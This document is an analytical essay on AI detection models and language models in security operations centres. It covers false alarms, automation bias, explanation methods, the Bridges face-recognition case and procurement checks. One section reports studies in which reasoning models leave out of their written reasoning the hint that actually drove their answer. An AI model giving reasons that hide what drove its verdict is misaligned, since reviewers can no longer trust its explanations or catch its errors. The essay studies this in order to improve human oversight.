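Alahmadi and colleagues took their title from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives. Practitioners' explanations showed that most of these were "benign triggers", in which the detector correctly recognises a pattern but the cause is legitimate. For example, many companies knowingly run outdated versions of the programming language Java, and each one raises an alert. Another rule searches for the words "drop table", a database command that attackers use to delete data. One customer sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding table, and every sale set off the alarm.

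An alert can be false even when the rule behind it is readable, but opacity makes it harder to check. An analyst who can read the "drop table" rule can dismiss the alert about the sale in seconds. If an opaque model had given the sale a score of 0.91, she would have had to search the customer's database for an attack that never happened. Afterwards she still wouldn't know what the model had reacted to or whether the next sale would raise an alert too.

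### How analysts use language models

The older research contains little about opaque models in daily use. Only two of the 20 practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey used tools based on machine learning, so complaints about false alarms in 2022 were largely about written rules. Thurner and colleagues cite work, including a 2023 study of 18 practitioners by Mink and colleagues, that found few centres were adopting AI, because staff doubted its reliability.

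Language models spread more easily because anyone can open one and type a question. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts wanted help with a computer command in 31% of the questions, typically to find out what it did, and with writing and editing in another 22%. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts use the model to interpret evidence and make the decisions themselves.

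This may be too reassuring. GPT-4's answers about commands often included guesses about the intent behind them and pointed out suspicious behaviour. If GPT-4 tells an analyst that a command is trying to log in without a password, it has nearly given a verdict, even though the analyst didn't ask for one. Singh and colleagues also had no data on whether the answers were correct or whether they helped analysts make better decisions. The analysts were volunteers, one of them asked roughly 600 of the questions, and the model had no access to eSentire's own systems. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that worked with eSentire on the study, plans a follow-up using two years of data and including analysts' experiences.

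There is some evidence that explaining alerts helps security teams investigate them faster. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, reports that *HuntGPT*, a 2023 prototype that explains unusual network events through a chat interface, cut investigation time by 37%. The survey also notes that the evaluation was limited.

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. When asked to rate five risks, almost all of them gave over-reliance the highest rating, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one head of security said. A few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager described how people might skip a review because the tool has worked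 well so far, then skip it again, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

Most practitioners therefore wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. But because attacks are rare, most of the extra alerts would be false and would lengthen the queue. The practitioners themselves named time pressure and exhaustion among the reasons analysts stop checking. Many also wanted the model to give its reasons, though one engineer pointed out that a model can reason soundly and still be wrong.

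These are opinions and self-reports, and the interviewers supplied the list of risks. They show what practitioners worry about, but not how often analysts have closed a real alert on a model's advice.

### When software closes the alert

Some centres have begun to automate part of the work. The head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that it already used a language model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. An analyst elsewhere defended automatic responses because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That is a fair point about false positives, but it doesn't cover cases where the software wrongly closes an alert and the thief stays logged in.

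Suppose the hospital's provider puts an AI agent between the detection model and the analysts, keeping the original threshold of 0.80. The agent closes 95% of the false alerts, but also 5% of the real ones. Analysts now get about 600 alerts a day instead of 10,100, and roughly one in six is real, so they can take each one seriously. This is a large improvement, but the agent also closes alerts for about five real attacks a day, along with some 9,500 false alerts. A reviewer who reopened 100 closed alerts at random every day would find a real attack about once every 19 days, and in that time the agent would have closed about 95 of them.

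The agent in effect adds a second threshold. This threshold has one advantage over the detection model's, because an alert the agent closes leaves a record that someone can look up once the theft is discovered.

Human analysts also close alerts wrongly, so a fair test would compare their error rate with the model's on the same alerts. Most research has not made this comparison. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) notes that evaluations of these tools focus on the system's performance and leave open how the system changes analysts' decisions and accountability.

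Some researchers have worked inside operations centres to study this. Two graduate students spent six months in a corporate centre for *Non Disruptive Disruption*. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent about fourteen months in a large university's centre, where they built an AI companion with the analysts and studied how the analysts used it on live alerts. Between 10 and 20 student analysts worked there at any one time, alongside two full-time analysts and two managers. The university centre is a good place to look for over-reliance, because the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed expected less experienced analysts to trust a model more readily. However, a centre staffed mostly by students may not resemble a bank's.

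### Advice that leaves no record

The provider knows about the agent it has installed, but may not know that an analyst has consulted a chatbot on her phone.

Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, studied the unapproved use of AI, known as "shadow AI", among Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. They interviewed 32 senior staff from 27 organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one organisation reported seeing no shadow AI, and one interviewee estimated that 80 or 90% of people used it. Employees, including some administrators with extensive access to their organisation's systems, mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, look things up and write code. Nobody reported a major incident or an unapproved agent acting on its own.

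Errors can be hard to trace. Suppose an analyst at the hospital's provider pastes a suspicious script into a public chatbot, which wrongly identifies it as a routine maintenance tool. She closes the alert and notes "maintenance script, harmless". When the attack comes to light, the record doesn't mention the chatbot, so the error looks like an ordinary human misjudgement. Her manager sends her on a course about scripts, while her colleagues continue to rely on the same chatbot.

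Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues similarly argue that informal, unlogged use makes it hard to attribute errors and unclear who is accountable for them. They infer this from interviews, not from an inquiry that failed for lack of records, and only one of the 32 interviewees had a role classed as security and risk. But security-conscious organisations may have the problem too. The head of security who had automated "impossible traveller" alerts also told Thurner and colleagues that employees forwarded data to their private email to put it into ChatGPT.

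A ban may not help much. Several of the Australian interviewees warned that it would drive people to their own devices, where the organisation can't see what they do. Many organisations offered an approved tool instead, which reduced unapproved use but didn't end it. eSentire's analysts, for example, reached GPT-4 through an internal gateway that let the company monitor their use. Singh and colleagues could study the 3,090 questions only because a record of them existed. Even approved software can be a problem if the supplier switches on an AI feature that nobody at the organisation has assessed.

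### Who can answer for a wrongly closed alert

Suppose the 40-gigabyte transfer was a theft and someone at the centre closed the alert. One head of security asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the manager, the head of security or the vendor is responsible.

The analyst who handles an alert may not be able to explain her decision about it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases drawn from the centre's own alarms. One was a scheduled security scan that looked like an intruder probing the network. The analysts had to decide whether each alarm was true or false and say why. They decided correctly in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. More expert or more confident analysts didn't explain their decisions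 any better.

Twelve people at one centre are a small sample, and with only two possible answers an analyst can be right by luck. The experiment also didn't involve an AI assistant, so opaque models aren't the only cause of bad explanations. Still, a wrong reason can do harm even when the decision was right. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees suggested that language models could triage alerts by comparing them with past ones and recommending the same response. If the centre closed an alert and recorded the cause as a backup when it was really a security scan, the model may treat the next unexplained transfer as a backup too.

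The analyst can fairly answer for what she did with the information in front of her, provided that she had time to look at it. The engineer can answer for raising the threshold. The hospital may have to answer for not telling the centre when its backups run. But if one person has to answer for the closed alert as a whole, it should probably be the centre's manager, because she decides how many alerts each analyst handles and which ones an agent may close. She would need to know:

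- the score, the threshold and the version of the model at the time
- what the analyst or agent could see, and what the hospital hadn't shared
- whether a person or an agent closed the alert, and with what help from other AI tools, approved or not
- how many other alerts the analyst had to deal with on that shift
- how often the centre had closed similar alerts that turned out to be real.

Much of this depends on what the centre recorded at the time. But to learn how often it wrongly closes alerts, somebody has to keep reopening closed ones. If a reviewer finds a real attack only once in nineteen days, the manager could easily go for weeks believing there were none.

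## Do explanations and human review supply the missing check?

A security centre that rarely discovers its own mistakes needs a way to catch wrong verdicts before anyone acts on them. Software can explain each verdict, or a person can review it first, ideally using the explanation to spot errors. Researchers have tested this with security analysts, students and army cadets. It helped inconsistently, and in several experiments people became more likely to agree with the software even when it was wrong.

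### Dividing a score between two features

Attribution methods give each feature of an input a share of the credit for the model's score. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records how the model scores each one. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to those scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights serve as the explanation, and they hold only for inputs similar to the original.

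Another popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. Take the hospital's transfer of 40 gigabytes at two in the morning, and suppose that the model considers only two features: the transfer is large (A) and it goes to a new address (B). The model gives a score of 0.1 to a transfer with neither feature, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.9 with both. How much credit A gets depends on whether it joins before or after B, so the method takes the average:

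| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| B first, then A | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to 0.8, which is exactly the difference between 0.9 and the starting score of 0.1. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is its average contribution over every possible order:

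φ(*i*) = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. EMBER's 2,351 features have far too many possible orders to try one by one. TreeSHAP provides a shortcut for decision trees, and for other models the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

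The analyst learns from these numbers that both features raised the score and that size counted for somewhat more, which may help her decide what to check first. But she could easily misread 0.45 as meaning that a small transfer would have scored 0.45 lower. Without A, the score falls by 0.7, to 0.2. Neither feature raises the score much alone. Most of the total increase (0.5 of 0.8) appears only when the two occur together, and the method splits that part equally between them.

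The values also depend on what counts as an ordinary transfer. In the table, it was a small one to a known address. Suppose the engineer instead compares the same transfer with the hospital's nightly backups, which are all large. The model and the score of 0.9 stay the same, but taking A "away" now changes nothing. The comparison therefore starts at 0.3, B adds 0.6 in either order, and A's value drops from 0.45 to zero.

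Neither calculation shows whether anybody is stealing data. A backup to a new storage company would have both features too.

The choice of comparison also causes problems in real models. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examines language models used to detect employees who misuse their access, for example by copying confidential files before they leave the company. The models learned from simulated workplace logs, and they give a high score to any day whose log they predict badly. To explain an alert, an engineer looks for patterns of activity inside the model that are stronger on days of misuse than on other people's days. In one dataset, choosing a different comparison group replaced many of the patterns. The five patterns Angdembay originally selected were active on only 14 of 73 further days of misuse, and those 14 days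 came from just two employees.

In another dataset, Angdembay removed the selected patterns from the model to test whether it used them. Its predictions got worse, but no more so on days of misuse than on ordinary days, which makes it hard to call the patterns signs of misuse. The score also partly reflected who the employee was. When the detector ignored how well it had predicted profile fields, such as organisational role and personality, its chance of correctly ranking an insider's day of misuse above one of the same person's ordinary days rose from 68% to 85%. An analyst who relied on the original alert might therefore have judged an employee's conduct partly on their profile.

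### More agreement, including with wrong verdicts

Engineers get some use out of explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the explanations organisations had deployed were for engineers debugging a model, not for the people the model affected. For example, an engineer who sees that a malware detector relies heavily on a file's date has found something to fix.

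There was much less evidence about security analysts. *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, noted a lack of user studies. An early one from outside the field, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), tested 159 people who knew the basics of explainable machine learning. In one experiment, 102 students judged whether a model was right in predicting that particular people earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged ten cases without SHAP values and then the same ten with them. Their accuracy was 59% without the values and 61% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Like analysts reviewing alerts, the students had to decide whether each prediction was true or false, although the task did not involve security.

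Newer experiments found larger effects. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sort simulated alerts with the help of an AI adviser. Each participant tried four kinds of explanation, with four alerts for each:

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
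| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| "What if" statement, such as how the alert's priority would change if the address were not on a threat list | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. People worked harder with the "what if" statements and got more right. Nobody judged alerts without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether these explanations are better than none. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. She calls for caution because the sample was small.

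*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares people who had access to explanations with people who did not. In the study, 57 people with some experience of AI reviewed 20 alerts about attacks on drone networks. The detector's verdict was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. One group saw only the verdict, another could also consult a dashboard with SHAP values and similar tools, and a third could ask a chatbot that drew on the same tools. Accuracy was 62% with the verdict alone, 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the chatbot.

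Somebody who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have scored 70%. Both groups with explanations agreed with the detector more often and did little better than the detector alone, so the result is less of a success for explanations than it seems. Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often participants kept a correct first answer when the detector wrongly disagreed. The rate was 57% without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot. As a check on the detector's errors, the chatbot was worse than no explanation, even though participants rated it slightly more useful than the dashboard.

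Experience might make analysts more or less sceptical. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) includes interviews with fraud analysts who had reviewed transactions with explanations. One analyst double-checked the explanations but expected to get faster after coming to trust them, presumably by checking less.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

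Many newer language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. These steps appear to give the kind of short reason that nobody could get from EMBER's 100 combined trees. They help a reviewer only if they are faithful, meaning they match how the model reached its answer.

Nobody can yet directly read the process that produces a model's answer, so researchers look for contradictions in the model's behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) identifies one sign of unfaithful reasoning: a model gives the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, and finds a different argument each time. Models that reason at length before answering did better, but were still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests that cut the written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer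 stays the same after testers insert a mistake, the model probably didn't depend on that step.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added a clue to multiple-choice questions and examined cases in which the model switched to the answer the clue suggested. The clue had almost certainly driven the answer in those cases, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. *Lie to Me* also reports that models vary sharply in how often they leave out important factors, so a good result for one model doesn't guarantee a good result for another.

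The hospital could run a simple version of this test. Suppose a language model labels the contractor's attachment malicious and gives suspicious commands in the program as the reason. An engineer then resubmits the same email with a different sender's name. If the verdict changes to "harmless", the name affected the verdict, but the model's explanation omitted it. An analyst with only the written explanation would have spent her time examining the commands.

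A false verdict can come with a plausible reason, and this affects even professionals. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial of a Microsoft AI agent that sorts suspicious emails. In the trial, 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 real emails. Some worked unaided, while others saw the agent's verdict and could open a short justification. Since the agent had made no mistakes on these emails, the researchers introduced some. For instance, they changed the verdict on a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 to "not malicious" and used the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

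| Agent's verdict | Measure | Unaided analysts | Analysts with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Reached the same verdict | 82% | 88% |
| Not malicious, correct | Reached the same verdict | 65% | 86% |
| Malicious, planted error | Made the same error | 48% | 54% |
| Not malicious, planted error | Made the same error | 17% | 46% |

Only the differences for "not malicious" verdicts were statistically significant. The analysts investigated for themselves when the agent labeled an email malicious, but were much more willing to accept its verdict when it labeled one not malicious. The agent had also sorted their emails to put those it labeled malicious first, so some of the effect may come from the order rather than the verdicts and reasons.

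The analysts had some reason to rely on the agent's "not malicious" verdicts, because the researchers had told them that 95% were correct. Of 1,000 emails that such an agent clears, 50 would be malicious. At the rates in the trial, analysts who saw the verdicts would miss 23 of those, and unaided analysts would miss about eight. But unaided analysts would also wrongly flag about 330 of the 950 harmless emails, compared with about 130 for analysts who saw the verdicts. Showing analysts the verdicts would therefore prevent about 200 false alarms but lead to about 15 more missed attacks.

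Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that people don't need to review the emails that the agent clears, and the product already closes them automatically. He estimates that analysts who skip those emails find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But the analysts with the agent caught 54% of the planted false clearances, and they would have caught none if those emails had been closed automatically.

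### How people treat a machine's advice

The analysts who accepted false reassurances showed automation bias, which can mean acting on a wrong alert or failing to act because no alert came. The opposite fault, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a security setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary, using three features such as the shape of its tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each of ten images, in which some of the features were partly or fully hidden. After most answers, they received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

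People's estimated chance of switching after advice from the AI rose and then fell with their background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% for those with the least background, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. A short course on AI might therefore make a reviewer trust it more without making her better at catching its errors.

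The curve is imperfect evidence of bias. It measures switching, which is the right response to good advice. Few respondents were near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Experience with the task also mattered. People who got none of the five practice images right switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

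In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials with an AI adviser, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. The estimates are 8% for cadets and 18% for the public when counting only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

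The cadets receive training in AI and in decision-making, and Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that this helped. There are other possible explanations. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The public also got only 52% of the practice images right, and people who do barely better than chance have little reason to prefer their own answers to an adviser's.

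Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is harder to interpret because it counts everyone who kept their first answer after receiving correct advice. The number of trials suggests that this includes people whose first answer was already correct.

But algorithm aversion can also cause deaths. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes a more confused situation, in which the aircraft's transponder indicated a commercial flight while officers reported that it was descending towards the ship. In both accounts, the human check made the outcome worse.

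Governments have relied heavily on human oversight of algorithms. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He argued that the policies also do harm, because involving a human makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. Green would instead require an agency to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before it could adopt an algorithm.

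### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only a score and its explanation gets no information that the model didn't have. To catch the model's errors, she needs evidence from another source. For the 40-gigabyte transfer, that could be the backup schedule or a phone call to the hospital's IT department. Her own opinion can also be independent evidence if she forms it before seeing the model's verdict. The unaided analysts in Microsoft's trial missed far fewer of the planted attacks, apparently in part because nobody had told them that the emails were safe.

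Software can support this by showing evidence without a conclusion. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that suggests which information is likely to matter for an alert and presents evidence for and against each type of attack, but doesn't recommend an answer. In a test with 13 people who were not security analysts, accuracy improved by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. The sample is tiny, and the tool learned what to suggest from simulated analysts because records of real ones are scarce. Still, it is encouraging that people became both faster and more accurate. Another option is to delay the AI's recommendation, though *ContextBuddy* warns that experienced analysts may then ignore good advice.

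Reviewers need time to examine the evidence they are given. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents switched their answers more often in the harder rounds, which were meant to put them under more pressure. A centre with thousands of alerts cannot review each one thoroughly, so it has to choose which to prioritise. One way is to have the model flag cases where it is unsure. Dreslin and Baweja describe a 2020 experiment in which an AI assistant highlighted cases on which experts would probably disagree, and the experts then reviewed more of those cases. This method misses errors that the model makes with confidence, so the centre would also have to check some confident verdicts at random.

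The reviewer must also be allowed to reject the model's output. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures can instruct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would come from the organisation's instructions rather than anyone's bias, so training the reviewer would not prevent them. A similar problem arises when an analyst must write a page of justification to overrule the model but can agree with one click. If she cannot realistically refuse, she serves mainly to take the blame for the model's errors, as in a moral crumple zone.

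Lastly, she has to find out when she was wrong. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents learned immediately whether they had identified a practice image correctly. An analyst who closes a real alert may not learn of the mistake for months, if ever, and until then each uneventful day makes the model seem reliable. A centre could borrow the method from Microsoft's trial and occasionally plant a known attack with a false "harmless" verdict. It would learn how many of these errors its reviewers catch, and the reviewers would have a reason to keep looking.

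A hospital can meet all these conditions for a few dozen decisions a week, but not for 10,000 alerts a day. At that volume, the choice of model matters more than the reviewer.

### A readable model or a well-tested one

Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models when a lot is at stake, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she reasons that an explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model. If it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. So it must sometimes be wrong about what the original does, and the user cannot tell when. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a points system, avoids this problem because the reasons people read are the ones that produce the result.

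Rudin disputes the common objection that interpretable models are less accurate. She argues that this is often untrue when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as a person's age or the number of failed logins, and that careful work on the data usually closes any gap. She makes the claim less firmly for images and other raw data. Her argument may also be harder to apply to malware, since many of the numbers that EMBER takes from a file, such as its byte counts, mean little to a human reader.

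Readable models can also perform badly. Anyone could read the Adobe Malware Classifier's single tree, but only testing revealed how many harmless files it flagged. A hospital can likewise measure an opaque model's errors on its own files without understanding any of the model's scores. Readable rules also create a security risk because attackers can read them. *SoK* lists the offensive use of explanations as a separate research topic. A supplier could show the rules only to its customers, but the rules might leak.

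We can compare an accurate opaque model with a less accurate readable one by how much of the analysts' time each takes. Suppose two models each catch 90 of the 100 malicious events in a day's 10 million, but the opaque one raises 1,000 false alerts and the readable one 10,000. If an analyst needs five minutes to check an unexplained alert, the opaque model's false alerts take about 83 hours of work a day. The readable model's false alerts take just as long if its reasons let her dismiss each one in 30 seconds, as with the rule about "drop table". If she needs a minute for each, the opaque model is better. If the two models are equally accurate, as Rudin would often expect, there is no reason to accept the opaque one.

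The contractor also could not have learned what was wrong with his program from any test result for the detector as a whole. When a decision targets a particular person, a readable model gives that person something to dispute, which seems worth a moderate loss of accuracy. For quarantining files, where mistakes are frequent but easy to undo, a well-tested opaque model is probably the better choice, as long as somebody repeats the tests after each update. The hospital can find out how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model only by running both kinds on the same month of its own traffic and counting the errors.

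## What can a buyer find out about a model it did not build?

A hospital can count a detector's errors on its own mail without the supplier's help, but it has to ask the supplier for most other facts about the model, including its training data. South Wales Police used face recognition software without finding out whether it worked equally well for everyone, and lost a court case over it.

### What South Wales Police did not know

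South Wales Police began a trial of live face recognition in April 2017. Cameras scanned passers-by, and NeoFace Watch, a program from the electronics company NEC, compared their faces with a watchlist. Edward Bridges took the force to court. He argued, among other things, that it had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. He said the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, though he did not claim that it was. A lower court found "an air of unreality" in this argument, but the Court of Appeal accepted it in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020).

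The force did not know whose faces NEC had used to train the software. It obtained a statement from a manager in the NEC group only after Bridges sued. The manager wrote that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the data's precise make-up, size and sources were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist whose evidence Bridges relied on, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias, but that he could not say whether the software was biased because he had not seen the data.

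The force also pointed out that its staff stopped nobody until two people, at least one of them a police officer, had decided to act on a match. The judges answered that people misidentify strangers too, and that the force could not use this check to find out whether the software was biased.

The force's other evidence came from a constable, Dominic Edgell, who reviewed 290 alerts from about a year of deployments and found 82 correct and 208 false. White north Europeans made up 98% of the people correctly matched and 98.5% of those wrongly matched, so he concluded that he had seen no ethnic bias. To compare error rates, he also needed to know how many people from each group had walked past without setting off an alert, but the system deleted their faces almost at once to protect their privacy.

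His percentages imply about 205 false alerts for white north Europeans and three for everybody else. Suppose that 100,000 people walked past the cameras. The two error rates then depend on who was in the crowd:

| Others as a share of the crowd | False alerts per 10,000 white north Europeans | False alerts per 10,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 21 | 100 |
| 1.5% | 21 | 20 |
| 10% | 23 | 3 |

So the same count is consistent with a system that is much worse for minorities, one that treats everyone alike, and one that is much worse for white people. Edgell's figures for women might also have prompted a question, since 82% of their alerts were false, compared with 66% for men. He noted that many of the women's false alerts involved two people NEC would call "lambs", whose features are so generic that the software kept matching others to them.

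The judges held that the force had failed in its duty because it had never checked, "either directly or by way of independent verification", whether NeoFace Watch was biased. They did not find that it was. They accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but the force could not hand its duty over to a supplier. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, read the case as a ruling on whether the government or the person affected has to test a government algorithm for bias. After *Bridges*, a public body cannot simply wait for somebody else to prove discrimination.

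Jain thought that confirming bias required, at a minimum, statistics about the training data. This seems too strict. An unbalanced training set is a reason to suspect bias, but the force could have measured the bias by asking volunteers of known sex and ethnicity to walk past the cameras and counting the errors for each group. This would have required many volunteers, but no confidential information from NEC.

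### Writing down what the buyer knows

Intelligence agencies buy AI too, and their mistakes can cost more. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, asked how British agencies could check systems that others had helped to build. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They identify three problems of governance:

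- Unequal information and skills. The agency often understands the product less well than the company that sells it.
- Diverging motives. Suppliers want to protect trade secrets and need stronger incentives to be open.
- Divided responsibility. Buyers and suppliers have not agreed on who should carry out which checks.

One proposed assurance process for buyers has four parts: a document called a system card, guidance on what counts as evidence, reviewers with the skills to judge that evidence, and contract terms that require the supplier to provide it.

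A system card describes a product, including any filters and screens around the model, whereas the more common "model card" describes only the model. Powell and Oswald also considered the structured arguments that safety engineers write, which Kroll recommends. These arguments make it clearer how each piece of evidence supports a claim, but they take a lot of work to write and are hard to compare.

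The card is meant for intelligence agencies, but a hospital could use one as well. For the detector that quarantined the contractor's program, the entries might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Summary** | | |
| System details | Malware detector, version 4.2, scans all incoming mail | Both |
| Objectives and dependence on the system | Keeps malicious files out; there is no second filter behind it | Hospital |
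| Roles | One engineer completes the card, another person reviews it | Hospital |
| Supply chain, licence, main findings, next review | A line on each; supply chain marked amber | Hospital |
| **2. Mission and law** | | |
| Scope of use | Quarantining files; nobody may act against a sender on a score alone | Hospital |
| Effect on staff and existing processes | Analysts check alerts; the finance office may wait for invoices | Hospital |
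| Options without AI | Block every program that arrives by email | Hospital |
| Legal basis | Rules on scanning mail that contains patients' data | Hospital |
| Licensing | The supplier may change the model without notice | Contract |
| **3. Supply chain** | | |
| Who built what | The supplier trained the model and a cloud company runs it; a contact at each | Supplier |
| Origin of data, hardware, computing power, model and system | Training files came "from customers"; no further details | Supplier |
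| Supply chain risk | Completed questionnaire, no site visit | Both |
| **4. Performance and security** | | |
| Performance | Error rates at several thresholds, on the supplier's files and the hospital's, by type of sender | Both |
| Security | Results of attempts to fool the detector, and known weaknesses | Supplier |
| **5. Ethics** | | |
| Fairness | Small firms get more false alarms than large ones | Hospital, once it has counted |
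| Transparency and accountability | Blocked senders get a notice with a reason, where there is one | Both |
| Empowerment | Senders can ask a person to review the file | Hospital |
| Privacy | The product sends copies of suspicious files to the supplier | Supplier |
| **6. Keeping the card current** | | |
| Skills | Two analysts have had training on the detector | Hospital |
| Monitoring and harm | Staff reopen a sample of cleared files; senders can report errors | Hospital |
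| Dates | New tests after each update, full review every year | Both |

The hospital can complete many of these fields alone, because they describe its own plans. They still matter. If the hospital had written down in advance that no one may act against a sender based on a score alone, the manager would have had to break a rule to strike off the contractor.

The supply chain fields are the hardest to complete. If the supplier won't help, Powell and Oswald expect the buyer to fill in what it can and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Entering "unknown" is useful because someone senior has to read it and approve the purchase despite the gap, so the buyer can't later claim it didn't know the information was missing.

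A supplier can also fill a model card with sales talk. One official complained to Powell and Oswald that people could "just write down an opinion" on a card. Powell and Oswald therefore want a short list of approved ways to support each entry, such as audits, performance tests and staged attacks, from which the buyer would choose to suit the use. They prefer this to making every supplier run the same tests. Identical tests would make products easy to compare, but a fixed set works poorly for qualities like fairness, and suppliers already have their own methods.

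The reviewers then have to understand what they are reading, and several interviewees said that government buyers lacked the knowledge to do this. Powell and Oswald recommend teams that combine technical, legal and ethical expertise, with experts on loan from other parts of government.

"Contract is king," as one police lawyer told them. A buyer has the most influence before it signs, so that is the time to secure:

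- the right to audit the system and make spot checks, with an independent expert examining trade secrets in a protected setting if necessary
- records of where the training data came from
- the results of tests for accuracy and bias
- a duty on the supplier to report and repair faults
- a saved copy of the system as it was when any harm occurred.

The supplier might instead warrant that the software is accurate and unbiased. A warranty could help the buyer recover money if that turns out to be false, but it doesn't help anyone discover that it is false. It probably wouldn't have been enough for South Wales Police either, because the force had to satisfy itself that the software was unbiased.

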